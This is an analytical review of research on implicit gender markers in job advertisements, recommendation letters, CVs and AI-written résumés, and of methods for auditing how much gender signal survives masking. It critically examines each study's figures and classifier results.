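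They first counted these words in 493 advertisements for 11 occupations on two Canadian websites. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. In 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo, the shares were 1.12% and 0.91%, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample. Even the larger gap in masculine words is less than one word in a 300-word advertisement.

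The researchers then wrote masculine and feminine versions of six advertisements. Forty-three students estimated, on average, that women made up 43% of the workforce when the wording was masculine and 49% when it was feminine. In later experiments, women found the masculine versions less appealing. *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality* (Gaucher, 2010) reported that men tended to prefer them. But masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, about eight times their share in real advertisements, so ordinary wording may have a much weaker effect.

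Everyone who applies for a job can read the same advertisement, so its wording is a clue to an applicant's gender only if women and men repeat it to different degrees. The link is more direct in a collection that covers many jobs, because a word copied from an advertisement, such as "competitive", may reveal something about the occupation, which is itself a clue to gender.

### Weaker results in other letters

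The pattern in letters is not consistent across fields. Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007), in *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation*, examined 886 letters for 235 men and 42 women who had applied for a chemistry or biochemistry post, and found more similarities than differences. Men's and women's letters did not differ in length, positive and negative language, or references to research and teaching, but according to Madera and colleagues, the men's letters contained more standout adjectives.

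The finding on doubt raisers has more support. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, an article about women faculty of colour, *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera et al., 2018) found more doubt raisers in women's letters, even after controlling for productivity and postdoctoral experience. A single doubt raiser in an otherwise positive letter was enough to lower readers' ratings of the applicant's competence. However, the 2018 study also used 624 letters for eight assistant professorships, apparently the same collection as in 2009, so it confirms the pattern outside medicine but only in one department.

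Studies of medical residency letters disagree. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (2026) found no significant gender differences in its main comparison of 431 neurology letters. When the researchers split the writers by academic rank, full professors used more gendered language about men than about women. The study compared three ranks on several measures, so one such result could easily be chance. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026) also found no gender difference in agentic or communal words in letters ChatGPT drafted for orthopaedic applicants.

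*Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* covers 1,707 letters and reports that those for men were longer, averaging 518 words against 492 for women. But three-quarters of the letters were about men, so the study's overall average of 498 words is possible only if those two figures were swapped. The study is therefore poor evidence that men get longer letters.

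### Low-power verbs in CVs

In *Professional Presentation and Projected Power* (2022), Yang, Njoto and colleagues recruited 2,000 full-time workers in the United States, half of them women, and asked each to submit a CV as if applying for their next promotion, copying from an existing one. They kept 1,789 CVs and sorted them into 16 occupational groups.

Yang and colleagues studied the verbs using an existing list that classifies them by the power they imply. "Lead" places the person acting above the other party, "assist" places them below, and "care" treats the two as equal. The researchers assumed that the applicant was the subject of every verb, then used logistic regression to relate verb counts to gender in 1,503 CVs, controlling for occupation and CV length.

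Women used significantly more low-power verbs, such as "assist", "learn" and "serve", and more equal-power verbs, such as "complete" and "analyze". Their use of high-power verbs did not differ significantly from men's. The list also rates verbs by agency. Men used more verbs of both high and low agency, but neither difference remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The agency ratings conflict with other word lists. For example, "support" is a high-agency verb in this list but a feminine word in the lists by Gaucher and colleagues.

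The size of the verb effect is unclear. Yang and colleagues standardised the counts and found a coefficient of 15.25 for low-power verbs. At that value, one standard deviation more of these verbs would multiply the odds that the author is a woman by about four million. These CVs can't contain a clue that strong, because the best classifier still made many mistakes when given the whole text. The power and agency counts cover the same verbs, so the regression probably didn't separate their effects well. That makes the direction of each effect less certain too.

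Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict each CV author's gender, once with all 1,503 CVs and once with 1,118 chosen so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. The table gives macro F1 scores for logistic regression and for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. Random guessing scored 0.50 on all the CVs and 0.48 on the balanced set.

| Text given to the classifier | All CVs: logistic regression | All CVs: RoBERTa | Balanced: logistic regression | Balanced: RoBERTa |
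|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Without personal names and pronouns | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Without any named people, places or organisations | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Balancing the occupations lowered logistic regression's score by 0.06, though some of that drop may come from having fewer CVs to learn from. Masking barely changed the score, partly because there was little to mask: Yang and colleagues had told participants to leave out their own names and those of their employers. RoBERTa's score of 0.57 is an average over five test runs whose results varied widely, so it does not show that removing names and pronouns hid the gender signal.

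A score of 0.66 on balanced data means the classifier is wrong about one CV in three. Some of its success comes from an explicit marker, because "woman" was still among the most predictive words after masking. Other highly predictive words were "child", "assist" and "attitude" for women, and "supervise", "technology" and "profit" for men.

The occupational groups are broad. Within education, "child" and "elementary" were typical of women's CVs, while "technology" and "lead" were typical of men's. The women's words may show only that they taught younger children, as women teachers in the US tend to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that women also tended to hold lower-ranking jobs within each group. A classifier may therefore be detecting differences between jobs rather than a feminine way of writing.

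### Nearly 9,000 anaesthesiology letters

The job varies less in letters to a single residency programme, because every applicant wants to train in the same specialty. Alexander and colleagues used 8,992 letters to a US anaesthesiology programme, 2,787 of them about women. They combined two published lists of gendered words and searched for every form of each word to convert male terms to female ones.

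They then trained three models to predict the applicant's gender: DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), RoBERTa and LLaMA-2. They trained each model on 80% of the letters and kept 10% for the final test. As a check, they first trained DistilBERT on letters with only the names removed, and it was right 99.9% of the time. The table shows the models' results on letters with the gendered words converted.

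| Method | Women correct | Men correct | Accuracy | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "man" | 0% | 100% | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| DistilBERT | 40.3% | 74.0% | 63.3% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa | 39.7% | 70.3% | 61.0% | 55.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 44.4% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 56.3% |

Always answering "man" would be 69% accurate. DistilBERT's 63% accuracy, which Alexander and colleagues describe as "well above chance", is well below that, and so are the other two accuracies. The abstract gives a figure of up to 68%, which is also below 69% and does not appear in the main results.

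The signal is weak but probably real. DistilBERT labeled 40% of the women and 26% of the men as women, a gap too wide to be luck in a test set of about 900 letters. Its labels were correct about 63% of the time, compared with about 57% for random guessing that labeled the same share of applicants as women. Of the applicants DistilBERT labeled as women, 59% were men.

Some of this signal may come from details that identify individual applicants rather than from gendered wording. Residency applicants usually submit several letters. Alexander and colleagues split the letters at random into training and test sets and do not mention keeping each applicant's letters together. If letters about the same applicant were in both sets, a model could have matched them by details of an unusual career and repeated the gender it had learned in training.

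The researchers used SHAP and a direct comparison of word frequencies to find the words that revealed gender. With SHAP, they linked "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" to women, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. They compared frequencies using TF-IDF, a score that rises with how often a word occurs in a text and falls with how many texts contain it. "Global" and "public" scored about twice as high in women's letters as in men's, and "health" and "child" about one and a half times as high. "Calm", "humble" and "respectful" scored about one and a half times as high in men's letters as in women's.

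These results only partly fit the stereotypes. "Warm" and "compassionate" were more typical of women's letters, but so were "outstanding", "research" and "leadership". Trix and Psenka had found repeated standout adjectives and repeated mentions of research in the men's letters. The strongest words for women seem to reflect experience in public and global health, just as "military" and "combat" reflect a military career. A classifier given only which of 251 topics each letter mentioned reached a macro recall of 56%, almost as high as DistilBERT's. Much of the signal may therefore lie in what referees write about rather than in how they phrase it.

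The masking itself may also have left a clue. The adjective with the largest difference in favour of women was "identifi", apparently a fragment of the placeholder "IDENTIFIER" that replaced some names. The placeholder was slightly more common in women's letters, perhaps because referees named women more often or the software found more of their names.

Alexander and colleagues also counted how often hiding a word changed DistilBERT's answer. Hiding "leadership" changed "man" to "woman" nine times and "woman" to "man" three times, so they conclude that the model associates the word with men. Yet the word's score is 18% higher in the women's letters. Of the ten TF-IDF words with the most lopsided counts, four pointed the opposite way from their frequency in the letters, though a model's weight for a word need not match its frequency. The researchers counted these changes only in letters that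 DistilBERT had classified correctly before they masked the revealing words and incorrectly after they retrained it without those words. Counts this small from such a selective sample are weak evidence about any single word.

Finally, they masked the ten most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. They did this once with the SHAP words and once with the TF-IDF words. Each cell shows accuracy, then macro recall.

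| Model | Gendered words converted | SHAP words also masked | TF-IDF words also masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.3%, 57.3% | 59.7%, 56% | 61.0%, 57% |
| RoBERTa | 61.0%, 55% | 58.5%, 57% | 55.5%, 54% |
| LLaMA-2 | 61.2%, 56.3% | 69.0%, 50.0% | 68.5%, 49.7% |

Masking the SHAP words changed macro recall for DistilBERT and RoBERTa by amounts small enough to be noise, and one of the changes was an increase. LLaMA-2 stopped distinguishing the genders and answered "man" for nearly every letter, which lowered its macro recall to 50% but raised its accuracy to 69%. The rise in accuracy therefore does not mean that masking made LLaMA-2 better at recognising gender.

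DistilBERT still had a macro recall of 57% after the researchers masked the same TF-IDF words for every model, so the letters still contained some gender signal. LLaMA-2's failure therefore does not show that the masking worked.

### The writer's own style

A classifier can use the applicant's own writing style in a CV, but a recommendation letter is in the referee's style, which is a clue to the applicant's gender only if women and men choose referees of different genders. They do, to some extent. In the psychology letters that Madera and colleagues studied, women wrote about 36% of the letters for women and 23% of those for men. Knowing that a woman wrote the letter would multiply the odds that the applicant is a woman by about 1.6. In the 2026 neurology study, the shares were 36% and 29%, which gives a factor of only 1.2.

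The referee's style probably adds little to what a masked letter reveals about the applicant, because a reader would have to guess the referee's gender before using it to infer the applicant's, and differences in style are small. In letters for master's programmes in computing, *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* found that female referees' letters were 5% longer and 6% more positive than male referees' letters. The gaps grew to 8% when the applicant was a woman and mostly disappeared when the applicant was a man. Madera and colleagues also found that style depended on both people's gender. When writing about women, male referees used more words about thinking, acting and achieving than female referees did.

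### Bias, self-presentation and real differences

The clearest evidence of biased description comes from an experiment described in *Why so Few, Still?*, in which 238 psychologists reviewed the same CV under either a woman's or a man's name. They made four times as many doubting comments when the name was a woman's, and differences between applicants cannot explain that result. But the psychologists knew the applicant only from a CV, and a referee who has worked with an applicant for years may rely less on stereotypes.

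With real letters, researchers can only control for the parts of an applicant's record that they can measure. Male and female applicants in *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* had similar exam scores, grades and numbers of activities, but their letters still differed in four of the word categories that the software measured, including leisure and biological processes. This is some evidence that referees describe similar people differently, though applicants with similar numbers of activities may have done different things. In the cardiothoracic study, the men's exam scores averaged the 61st percentile and the women's the 51st, so a difference in praise there could partly reflect performance.

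Women may also describe the same work more modestly than men do. This would explain the low-power verbs in their CVs, but women holding more junior jobs, where "assist" is accurate, would explain them equally well. Women's CVs also had 15% longer education sections and 24% longer qualifications sections than men's. Yang and colleagues suggest that women may give more detail because employers judge them more harshly, but also note that US women have more education on average. Comparing people with the same employer, job title and grade would help separate self-presentation from seniority. The causes can combine, because a referee who works from an applicant's CV may repeat its modest wording.

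## Gender clues that language models add when they write

Bias, modesty and real differences between people are hard to separate in human writing, because a referee doesn't write about the same applicant under two names. But researchers can give a language model one set of facts, change only the name, and compare the documents it writes. Any systematic difference between them comes from the model.

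A language model writes one token at a time, usually drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the whole prompt, including the name. Given a prompt about a nurse who has run a night shift since 2015, the model might write that the nurse "leads", "coordinates" or "supports" the team. If "supports" has a probability of 30% when the name is Helen and 20% when it is Henry, the verb is 1.5 times as likely for Helen, which makes it a clue that the nurse is a woman. Deleting the name afterwards leaves the verb in place. A résumé involves dozens of such choices, so even small differences can add up to a strong signal of gender.

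Models also invent facts when the prompt supplies too few. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical male or female names (Stanford University, 2025). ChatGPT made the women slightly younger and less experienced, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. Masking doesn't remove a difference like this, and an employer could hardly delete the years of experience from a résumé.

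*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) cites 2023 work by Wan and colleagues as evidence that language models can write heavily biased reference letters. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026) found no gender difference in agentic or communal words in letters for orthopaedic applicants. It used 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, and counted words in 28 categories. With 30 pairs, such a test would often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Counting by category can also miss a signal carried by one or two words, as most of it was in a study of German résumés.

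### Thirty profiles and forty names

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires from a German job-matching service. The answers covered skills, education, languages and job preferences, but not names, ages, genders, employers or dates. The researchers drew 30 of the 3,542 complete profiles at random and paired each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Every surname appeared once with a man's first name and once with a woman's, and the researchers set every applicant's age to 40. Each language model wrote one résumé for every pairing of profile and name, which made 1,200 résumés per model, half of them for women.

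The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba. The prompt asked for a realistic one-page résumé and told the model to fill in anything missing. It gave the same qualifications for all 40 names, but the models invented the employers, past jobs and hobbies.

Leininger and colleagues then masked the résumés. They deleted the section with personal details and removed names everywhere else. They removed the feminine ending *-in* from German job titles, so *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into a single term, "Kauf-mann/-frau". Finally, they reduced each word to its dictionary form and dropped words that occurred in fewer than ten résumés.

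Their gender classifier was a sparse logistic regression on TF-IDF scores. It was sparse because the fitting procedure penalises the size of every weight, which sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of useful words. The researchers chose the simplest version that performed about as well as the best one. They repeated the procedure 30 times, each time training on about 80% of the profiles and testing on the rest, so that memorising profiles could not improve the results. They used the same method to predict whether the name was German or Turkish.

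The table shows average results. Chance is 50% for accuracy and 0.5 for AUC.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 52.1% | 0.540 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 68.7% | 0.686 | 56.6% | 0.579 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.0% | 0.754 | 50.0% | 0.503 |
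| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 63.6% | 0.683 | 50.0% | 0.499 |

For Gemini, the classifier was wrong about only one résumé in eight. Yang and colleagues' classifiers did worse on CVs people had written themselves, with macro F1 scores of about 0.7 or less once occupations were balanced. The comparison is loose because the languages and methods differ. Still, the human CVs described real women and men with different careers, while the German résumés came from the same 30 profiles.

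The Qwen figures come from models that sampled each token from the 20 most likely candidates. When Leininger and colleagues raised this number to 64, gender accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each model size. Larger Qwen models had higher accuracy but not always higher AUC, so the results don't show a clear effect of size.

### Why the neutral word marked women

On average, the classifier needed only about five words for GPT-4o-mini, seven for Gemini and eleven for the middle-sized Qwen model. It kept *Fachkraft* in all 30 runs for all three models, and the word always pointed to a woman.

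The German word *Fachkraft* ("specialist" or "skilled worker") can refer to anybody. Writers who want inclusive language often choose it over *Fachmann*, for a man, and *Fachfrau*, for a woman. GPT-4o-mini seems to have used *Fachmann* freely for men but preferred *Fachkraft* to *Fachfrau* for women, so the neutral word became a sign that the person was a woman.

The masking rule couldn't remove that pattern, because it merged *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* and left *Fachkraft* unchanged. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect if 60 of every 100 résumés contain one of the three words.

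| Word | Per 100 men's résumés | Per 100 women's résumés |
|---|---|---|
| *Fachmann*, as written | 50 | 0 |
| *Fachfrau*, as written | 0 | 10 |
| *Fachkraft*, as written | 10 | 50 |
| "Fach-mann/-frau", after the merger | 50 | 10 |
| *Fachkraft*, after the merger | 10 | 50 |
| One term for all three words | 60 | 60 |

After the merger, "Fach-mann/-frau" looks neutral but still favours a man by 5 to 1, and *Fachkraft* favours a woman by the same ratio. Replacing all three words with one term would remove the signal in this example. The actual classifier for GPT-4o-mini matched this example, treating "Fach-mann/-frau" as evidence of a man in all 30 runs. In Saran and George's biographies, the neutral replacement "performer" similarly kept part of the signal from the words it replaced.

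Leininger and colleagues conclude that the signal comes mainly from subtle choices between neutral words, not from overtly gendered wording. This fits only one of GPT-4o-mini's two main clues. The other, *Fachmann*, contains the German word for "man", so it was an explicit gender marker that the masking rule had disguised.

Gemini's résumés support the conclusion better. The word that consistently pointed to men in them was *Profi*, short for "professional", which has no separate feminine form. Its weight was less than a tenth of *Fachkraft*'s. Grammar may contribute to the pattern, since *Fachkraft* is a feminine noun and *Profi* a masculine one, regardless of the person's gender. A model trained on many sentences in which "she" refers back to *Fachkraft* could link the word to women for that reason alone.

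A longer list of synonyms would therefore have weakened the signal, but Leininger and colleagues did not retrain the classifier without *Fachkraft*, so it is unclear by how much. In the middle-sized Qwen model's résumés, *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") also pointed to men in all 30 runs. The second word fits the stereotype of agentic language, but German lists of agentic and communal words showed no consistent gender difference across the models. A check based only on such lists would have passed résumés from which a simple classifier could identify gender almost nine times in ten.

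German allows more of this kind of signal than English. English has a few comparable sets, such as "chairman", "chairwoman" and "chair", but "specialist" and "consultant" have only one form. The study may also understate how much gender information ordinary masking would leave in German text. An experienced consultant is an *erfahrener Berater* if male and an *erfahrene Beraterin* if female, so changing only the noun would leave a gendered ending on the adjective. The researchers removed those endings from the classifier's input by reducing all words to their dictionary forms.

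### Almost no signal for ethnicity

The same résumés revealed little about whether the name was German or Turkish. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier most often kept the word *Muttersprache* ("mother tongue"), which came mainly from entries listing Turkish as a native language. For Gemini, it most often kept *Austausch* ("exchange"), which appeared in phrases about intercultural or international exchange. Both words are plausible clues, but the classifier gave them weights close to zero.

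One likely reason is that German grammar constantly makes a writer choose between male, female and neutral job titles, while nothing comparable makes the writer indicate whether a person is German or Turkish. The method also contributes, because a sparse classifier tends to discard weak or rare clues, and one that discards everything scores exactly 50%. "Turkish (mother tongue)" would be strong evidence in any résumé that contained it, but it would barely change the average if few did. The 56.6% accuracy for the largest Qwen model suggests that the ethnicity signal is sometimes present.

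All of these results come from 30 profiles, one prompt and fairly small models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers held out profiles but not names, so the training and test résumés came from the same 40 names. Memorising 40 people with a list of five or seven words would be difficult, but a test on new names would have shown whether it happened.

### The Bocconi experiment in English

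A larger experiment also found the problem in English. *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, 60 per model for each occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

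Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompts. They then removed names, pronouns and other direct references and trained a classifier on the remaining text. It identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if there were equal numbers of women and men. Occupation should not have helped the classifier, because random assignment made a résumé for an electrician as likely to be for a woman as for a man.

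Antipov reports that the women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The differences in content shrank when the researchers gave the models details about education and experience. This fits the idea that a model relies on stereotypes most when it has gaps to fill. It also suggests that the 81% figure is too high for an applicant who pastes in a full work history and asks only for better phrasing.

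In a smaller experiment with a similar result, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 profiles balanced by gender. The suggested job titles were similar for women and men, but the adjectives describing the candidates differed.

### Scores and pay

The Bocconi researchers also had the models score the applicants and recommend salaries. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and about 2.7% higher where they hold more than 80%. The gap almost disappeared when averaged over all occupations. In comments published in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this cancellation may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

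A small gap in scores can matter when many applicants are close to the cut-off. In a simulated first round of selection for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

These gaps don't measure what the wording alone does, because the models could also react to the applicant's stated gender. Write S(a, b) for the average score of a résumé that a model wrote for gender *a* and that the researchers then labelled as gender *b*. The full gap between men and women has two parts:

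S(man, man) − S(woman, woman) = [S(man, man) − S(woman, man)] + [S(woman, man) − S(woman, woman)].

The first bracket compares two differently worded résumés under the same label, and the second compares the same résumé under two labels. Masking the label removes only the second part. Antipov reports that the researchers tested both parts and found that each contributed, but does not give the sizes of the contributions. If both parts work against women in male-dominated occupations, the wording accounts for less than the full 2.7%.

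The pay results are even less informative about implicit markers. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended on average 1.6% less pay for women than for men with comparable details, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In the occupations with the widest real pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When the researchers signalled gender with a first name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

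Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little. Carrasco Farré points out that asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the gap it was supposed to correct. The instructions applied to the models' judgments as well as their writing, so the results don't show whether a better prompt could produce neutral wording.

Which gender the scoring favours is also less settled than whether it is biased. In an abstract for an earlier version of the Bocconi study, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, and more so when models both wrote and screened the applications. By 2026, with newer models, the average gap was close to zero. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 27 models on 177 occupations and found an advantage for women over comparable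 men. These results don't change the finding on wording, because a model can write recognisably different résumés for women and men even if another model scores them equally.

### Models that fill in a missing gender

Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt. If the prompt doesn't include a name, the model can't adapt its wording to it, but the applicant's own language may still be a clue to gender. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. Implicit gender markers in a prompt could therefore lead a model to add new ones to its answer.

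A model may also guess a person's gender and state it outright. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 640 short English texts, which average 66 words. The texts were written by 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States. Each is about a person identified by a name, occupation, title or family role. Depending on the assignment, the writer used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person.

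In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text, once as journalism and once as humour. They counted an error when the model added a gendered pronoun that the original did not support or changed the gender given in the original.

When the original text used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she", much as people tend to assume a person is male.

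One text mentioned a social worker who visited to discuss ramps and rails for somebody's grandmother. The text didn't give the social worker's gender, but Gemini's version used "her" and "lady". In another, a park warden stopped the writer during a hunt, and GPT-4o's news story made the hunter a man. The models also treated couples as a man and a woman. Where a text had Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband".

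Errors were most common for titles and family roles, but some of those cases are debatable. For example, one original text referred to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and Kotek and colleagues counted the model's "she" as an error even though "Mrs." is an explicit gender marker. The results for occupations are better evidence about implicit markers, although the error rates were lower.

Unlike a model that adapts its wording to a known name, a model given only a masked text cannot add information about the person's real gender unless it recognises the person. Any gender it states is a guess from clues already in the text. If nine in ten nurses are women and the model writes "she" for every nurse, a reader who trusts the pronoun treats a 90% probability as a certainty and is wrong about every man. Researchers who label biographies by counting pronouns would make the same mistake with texts a model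 had rewritten.

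## Measuring how much gender is left in a text

A gender classifier's score on masked texts is simple to compute but easily misread. In several studies of letters and biographies, part of the result could be due to names that the masking missed or to how researchers split the texts. Careful auditors rule out such explanations one at a time.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts by masking the texts and checking for names and other explicit markers that the masking missed. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) does this by prompting a language model twice, first to tag the applicant's names and gendered words and then to look for any it missed. The prompts exclude words about other people, so in "his wife" the model would tag "his" but not "wife". In Saran and George's biographies, "wife" was the strongest clue that the subject was a man.

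Next, the auditor splits the texts into a training set and a test set, keeping related texts in the same set so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising people. Leininger and colleagues did this with their profiles, and again when tuning the classifier. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, split Facebook comments by the person addressed. In their data, nine female tennis players had received 184,000 comments and one male player 29,000. A classifier could learn from this that "tennis" indicates a woman, because of who those ten players were rather than how the public writes to women.

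The auditor balances the sample by occupation before training. Suppose a sample contains 100 nurses, 87 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 26 of them women. Always guessing "woman" is right 56.5% of the time. Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 80.5% of the time, even though this rule detects no difference between women and men in the same job. The auditor can prevent this by using equal numbers of women and men from each job, which means discarding some texts.

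The auditor then trains the classifier on masked text, because a classifier trained on unmasked text would rely on pronouns and names. The auditor compares the classifier's score with the majority baseline. The score also needs a margin of error, which is about three percentage points either way for an accuracy near 60% on 900 unrelated test letters. The margin is wider when the texts are related. Leininger and colleagues had 240 résumés in each test, but these came from only six profiles, and the AUC for GPT-4o-mini's résumés had a standard deviation of 0.046 across the 30 runs.

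Finally, the auditor checks which words produced the score. In the residency letters, one of the most revealing "adjectives" was a fragment of the placeholder that had replaced names. An auditor who skipped this step would count the fragment as an implicit marker instead of fixing the masking and starting again.

### Why a classifier gives only a lower bound

With equal numbers of women and men, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach in the long run is

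½ + ¼ × Σ |P(text | woman) − P(text | man)|,

where the sum covers all possible texts. Under complete masking every difference is zero, so the maximum is 50%. Nobody can compute the sum for real texts, but no classifier can beat the maximum except by luck. If one is right 60% of the time, the texts contain at least enough signal for 60%. If it is right 50% of the time, the maximum could still be anything from 50% to 100%.

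In an extreme case, a classifier can miss gender information that is fully present in the text. Suppose half of women's biographies contain both "led" and "family" and the other half contain neither, while half of men's biographies contain only "led" and the other half only "family". Each word then occurs in half of the biographies of each gender. A logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word can do no better than chance overall if it must be equally accurate for both genders, whereas a classifier that considers the two words together is always right.

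Existing tools for detecting gender can also be inaccurate. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) tested online services that guess a writer's gender. One of them, Readable, advertised 70% accuracy but correctly classified only 47.8% of comments on Reddit and 41.6% on Tumblr. A user who relied on it might conclude that the comments reveal nothing about gender. Training a model to detect gender can also fail, as when LLaMA-2 began to output "man" for nearly every residency letter.

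An auditor can first test the classifier on texts that certainly contain a gender signal. Alexander and colleagues did this with letters that still had their pronouns, and DistilBERT was almost always right. That rules out a broken classifier, but a model that can use "she" may still miss a subtle difference in praise. A better control would contain clues about as weak as those the auditor is looking for.

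The lower bound covers all the gender information left in the text, including explicit markers that the masking missed. It is a lower bound on the implicit markers only if the masking removed every explicit marker and no person appears in both sets.

### Word counts, fine-tuned models and prompted models

Word-count models need little computing power, accept texts of any length and have weights researchers can inspect. Fine-tuned models such as BERT can use context but often cut off long texts. In Saran and George's tests, BERT did better than the word-count models on the short biographies but worse on the longer Wikipedia ones.

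A newer or larger model does not always detect more of the gender left in a text. DistilBERT did slightly better than the much larger LLaMA-2 on the residency letters. Leininger and colleagues chose word counts to see which words mattered, and they note that richer representations might have found more.

Prompted language models need no labelled texts and can draw on general knowledge. The strongest recent results come from Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, who wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. The models they prompted recovered gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98. For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied how many of these details each résumé included:

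| Details in the résumé | Macro F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

We can infer little about ordinary résumés from these scores, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypes, such as "baking pastries" for women and "building custom PCs" for men. The 4,000 résumés with added details also contain only 40 different sets of details, five for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The experiment is a good positive control because it shows that recent models recognise such stereotypes almost perfectly.

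Prompted models did much worse on speeches in the European Parliament. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked five models to guess the speaker's gender. Mistral Large was right 63.6% of the time, with an AUC of 0.585 and F1 scores of 0.73 for men and 0.45 for women. The proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better and leaned less towards men. Formal policy speeches probably contain fewer clues than a list of hobbies, so the gap between the two studies reflects the texts at least as much as the models.

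A prompted model also has its own default guess. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four models assigned a sex to the patients in short case descriptions. ChatGPT chose "female" in 70% of cases and Gemini in 36%. If half the patients had been women, ChatGPT would have been wrong about at least 20% of all patients and Gemini about at least 14%, however many clues the descriptions contained. All four models labelled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male, so the medical specialty seems to have outweighed any details about the individual patient.

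AUC avoids the problem of a model's default, but it requires a score for each text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* shows how to get one from Flan-T5, a Google model, by giving it each story and comparing the probabilities of "male", "female" and "none" as the start of its answer. The paper checked the resulting labels on 9,600 stories in which the character's gender had been specified. The labels matched in 90.5% of cases, gave the other gender in 5.5% and were "none" in 4.0%. Most of these stories contained gendered pronouns, so the check doesn't show how well Flan-T5 would do on masked text.

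### Finding the words responsible

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a gender occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, gender) = log [P(word, gender) / (P(word) × P(gender))].

In a set of 1,000 invented biographies, half are about women. "Volunteer" appears in 45 women's biographies and 15 men's, so P(word) is 0.06 and P(word, woman) is 0.045. With natural logarithms, the PMI for women is log [0.045 / (0.06 × 0.5)] = log 1.5, or about 0.41. For men it is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is log 3, which means that the word's presence triples the odds that the subject is a woman.

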